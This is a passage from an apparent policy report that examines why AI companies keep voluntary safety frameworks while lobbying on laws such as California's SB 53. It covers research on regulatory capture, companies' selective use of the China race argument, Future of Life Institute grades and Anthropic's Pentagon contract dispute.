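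A company may see no conflict between its framework and its lobbying because it expects the framework to delay it less than a law would. Suppose a safety step takes one month, and the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a close rival will make it want to skip the step. The expected delay is 0.8 months under its own framework, which it can change, and a full month under a law, which it can't. The company therefore has a reason to oppose the law even if the law and the framework require the same step.

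That reason is much weaker for SB 53, which leaves developers free to revise their frameworks. A company that mainly wanted to keep its freedom to back out would therefore resist SB 1047 strongly and SB 53 only mildly. OpenAI roughly fits this pattern, since it came round to SB 53 within a year of the bill's passage.

Plenty of evidence shows that companies loosen their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous limits. Some made the pledges conditional on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

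Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's seven reviewers, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the frameworks do. OpenAI's competitor clause, for example, does not permit a change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

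The index's evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Those pauses show that both companies were willing to lose time, but not that their written promises made them do so, because either company might have paused without a framework.

### Do customers, staff, insurers or foreign governments require one?

Foreign law helps explain why companies have kept and expanded their frameworks, but it can't explain the earliest ones, which companies published before any law required them. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Of the five, xAI most strongly supports this explanation, because the same reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

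OpenAI's letter to Newsom fits this explanation and the forestalling one equally well. A company that has to write a framework for Europe would naturally ask California to accept the same document.

Legal pressure doesn't always lead a company to publish a full framework, though. Mistral, the leading European developer, has to obey European law, but the reviewers were still telling it to publish a full framework in July 2026. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so two years later. The reviewers attributed its rating largely to China's regulations.

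There is much less public evidence about customers, insurers and staff. A bank might reasonably ask about a developer's safety testing before buying its model, as might an insurer before insuring the developer, but no developer appears to have said that it keeps its framework for that reason. Staff could matter because they can leave or speak out, but Meta is a reason to doubt that they matter everywhere. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, yet Meta's framework became more detailed.

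### What does research on lobbying show?

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how companies try to influence American AI policy, focusing on regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying alone doesn't count.

In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The lead researcher asked about companies' goals, then showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Other members of the team sorted the answers into categories.

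| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts called it important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

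Safety frameworks and the race argument both came up in interviews as examples of agenda-setting. One interviewee reported that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. Experts also worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set the agenda for regulation and reassure policymakers that companies are being thoughtful. A company could therefore use both to resist regulation, citing its framework to make a law look less necessary and the race with China to make it look dangerous.

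Wei and colleagues don't claim that companies intend this, and they add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

One interviewee suggested that large companies may support regulation because they want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. This explanation fits later events quite well, although the sample is small and the interviewees were describing companies from the outside. They also spoke before the Seoul commitments, when few developers had frameworks.

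Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage rather than interviews for *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed articles about large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is a good record of what companies did in public, but it is a poor source for why a company kept its framework.

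### Is Anthropic using safety to capture regulators?

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, tend to distrust companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear about AI as a strategy for regulatory capture, and blamed the company for the rush of state AI bills.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how capture could happen without anyone behaving corruptly. Legislators know they don't understand AI, so they ask for help from people who do. Many of those people work for dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the outcome.

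Anthropic stands to gain from some of the rules it supports. If it already runs a test, a law requiring everyone to run it slows less careful rivals and adds almost nothing to Anthropic's costs. But SB 53's main duties affect few start-ups. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions of dollars. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a law that benefits Anthropic counts as capture only if it also harms the public.

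Sacks accepts that a worried company may slow itself down, so he doesn't seem to object to frameworks that bind only the company that wrote them. This is consistent, because a rule that Anthropic applies only to itself doesn't burden its competitors.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position in more detail. It argues that AI companies or the professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could capture a central government regulator. It proposes private governance as an alternative.

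The objection can still apply indirectly to a voluntary framework. If legislators copy a company's framework into law, as they partly did with SB 53, the company has helped write its competitors' rules. Anthropic has openly hoped for something like this. The objection also applies to private regulators, which Wei and colleagues include among the intermediaries through which an industry can influence policy.

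### Do companies use the China argument selectively?

Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies bring up China only when they want to avoid a rule. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, calls the story of an escalating US–China race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. He argues that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence.

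One of his co-authors drew on their joint research for a Transformer article that traces the argument to 2017. That year, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding. An official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate was questioning him about a privacy scandal, Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

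Companies have also used China to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, said America would win by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wanted to stop chip sales to China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission, by Transformer's count.

In each of these cases, the company concluded that beating China required something that would also help its business. This is good evidence that business interests affect how companies use the argument. It doesn't show that they are insincere, and the article acknowledges that some people who make the argument are true believers. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

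The Future of Life Institute looks more directly at whether companies' lobbying matches their stated concern for safety. Its index counts policy engagement as one of ten indicators under "information sharing" rather than grading lobbying separately, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. The table shows the July 2026 grades for five American developers and the index's recommendations about their lobbying.

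| Developer | Safety framework | Information sharing, including lobbying | Recommendation on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B+ | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | Align policy positions with its safety commitments |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Align policy positions with its leaders' safety commitments |
| Meta | C- | D+ | None |
| xAI | D | D | None |

The institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The index doesn't make this criticism of Meta, but it lists only a few priorities for each company, so the omission isn't an endorsement. The institute itself campaigns for AI regulation, and one of its outside reviewers leads an advocacy group with the same aim, so both may be quicker than others to see opposition to a bill as inconsistent with caring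 about safety. OpenAI changed its position on several laws around or after the June cut-off.

If companies kept frameworks mainly to forestall laws, the strongest opponents of regulation should have put the most work into them. But Anthropic, the most supportive of regulation, has the best grade, and xAI, which went to court over a state AI law, has the worst of the five. However, if good frameworks make legislators less worried about the whole industry, a company with a weak framework benefits from the others' frameworks. Five companies are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

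### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government officials sometimes object to limits that a company sets for itself. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

The dispute was about usage restrictions, which limit what customers may do with a model, whereas a safety framework restricts the developer. In principle, Anthropic could meet every condition in its framework and still let the Pentagon use the model however it liked. So the dispute doesn't show that the government objects to safety frameworks, but it does show that a rule can cause a political fight even if it isn't a law, at least when the government is the customer.

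Anthropic kept its restrictions when changing them would have saved the contract. This is evidence against the idea that companies give up their own rules as soon as they become expensive, though only for this kind of rule. Other usage restrictions have been less durable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

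Even the limits Anthropic kept have been hard to apply. After an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, interviewers pressed Amodei on whether his company's model had played a part. He admitted that he didn't know how the military had used it, but said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.
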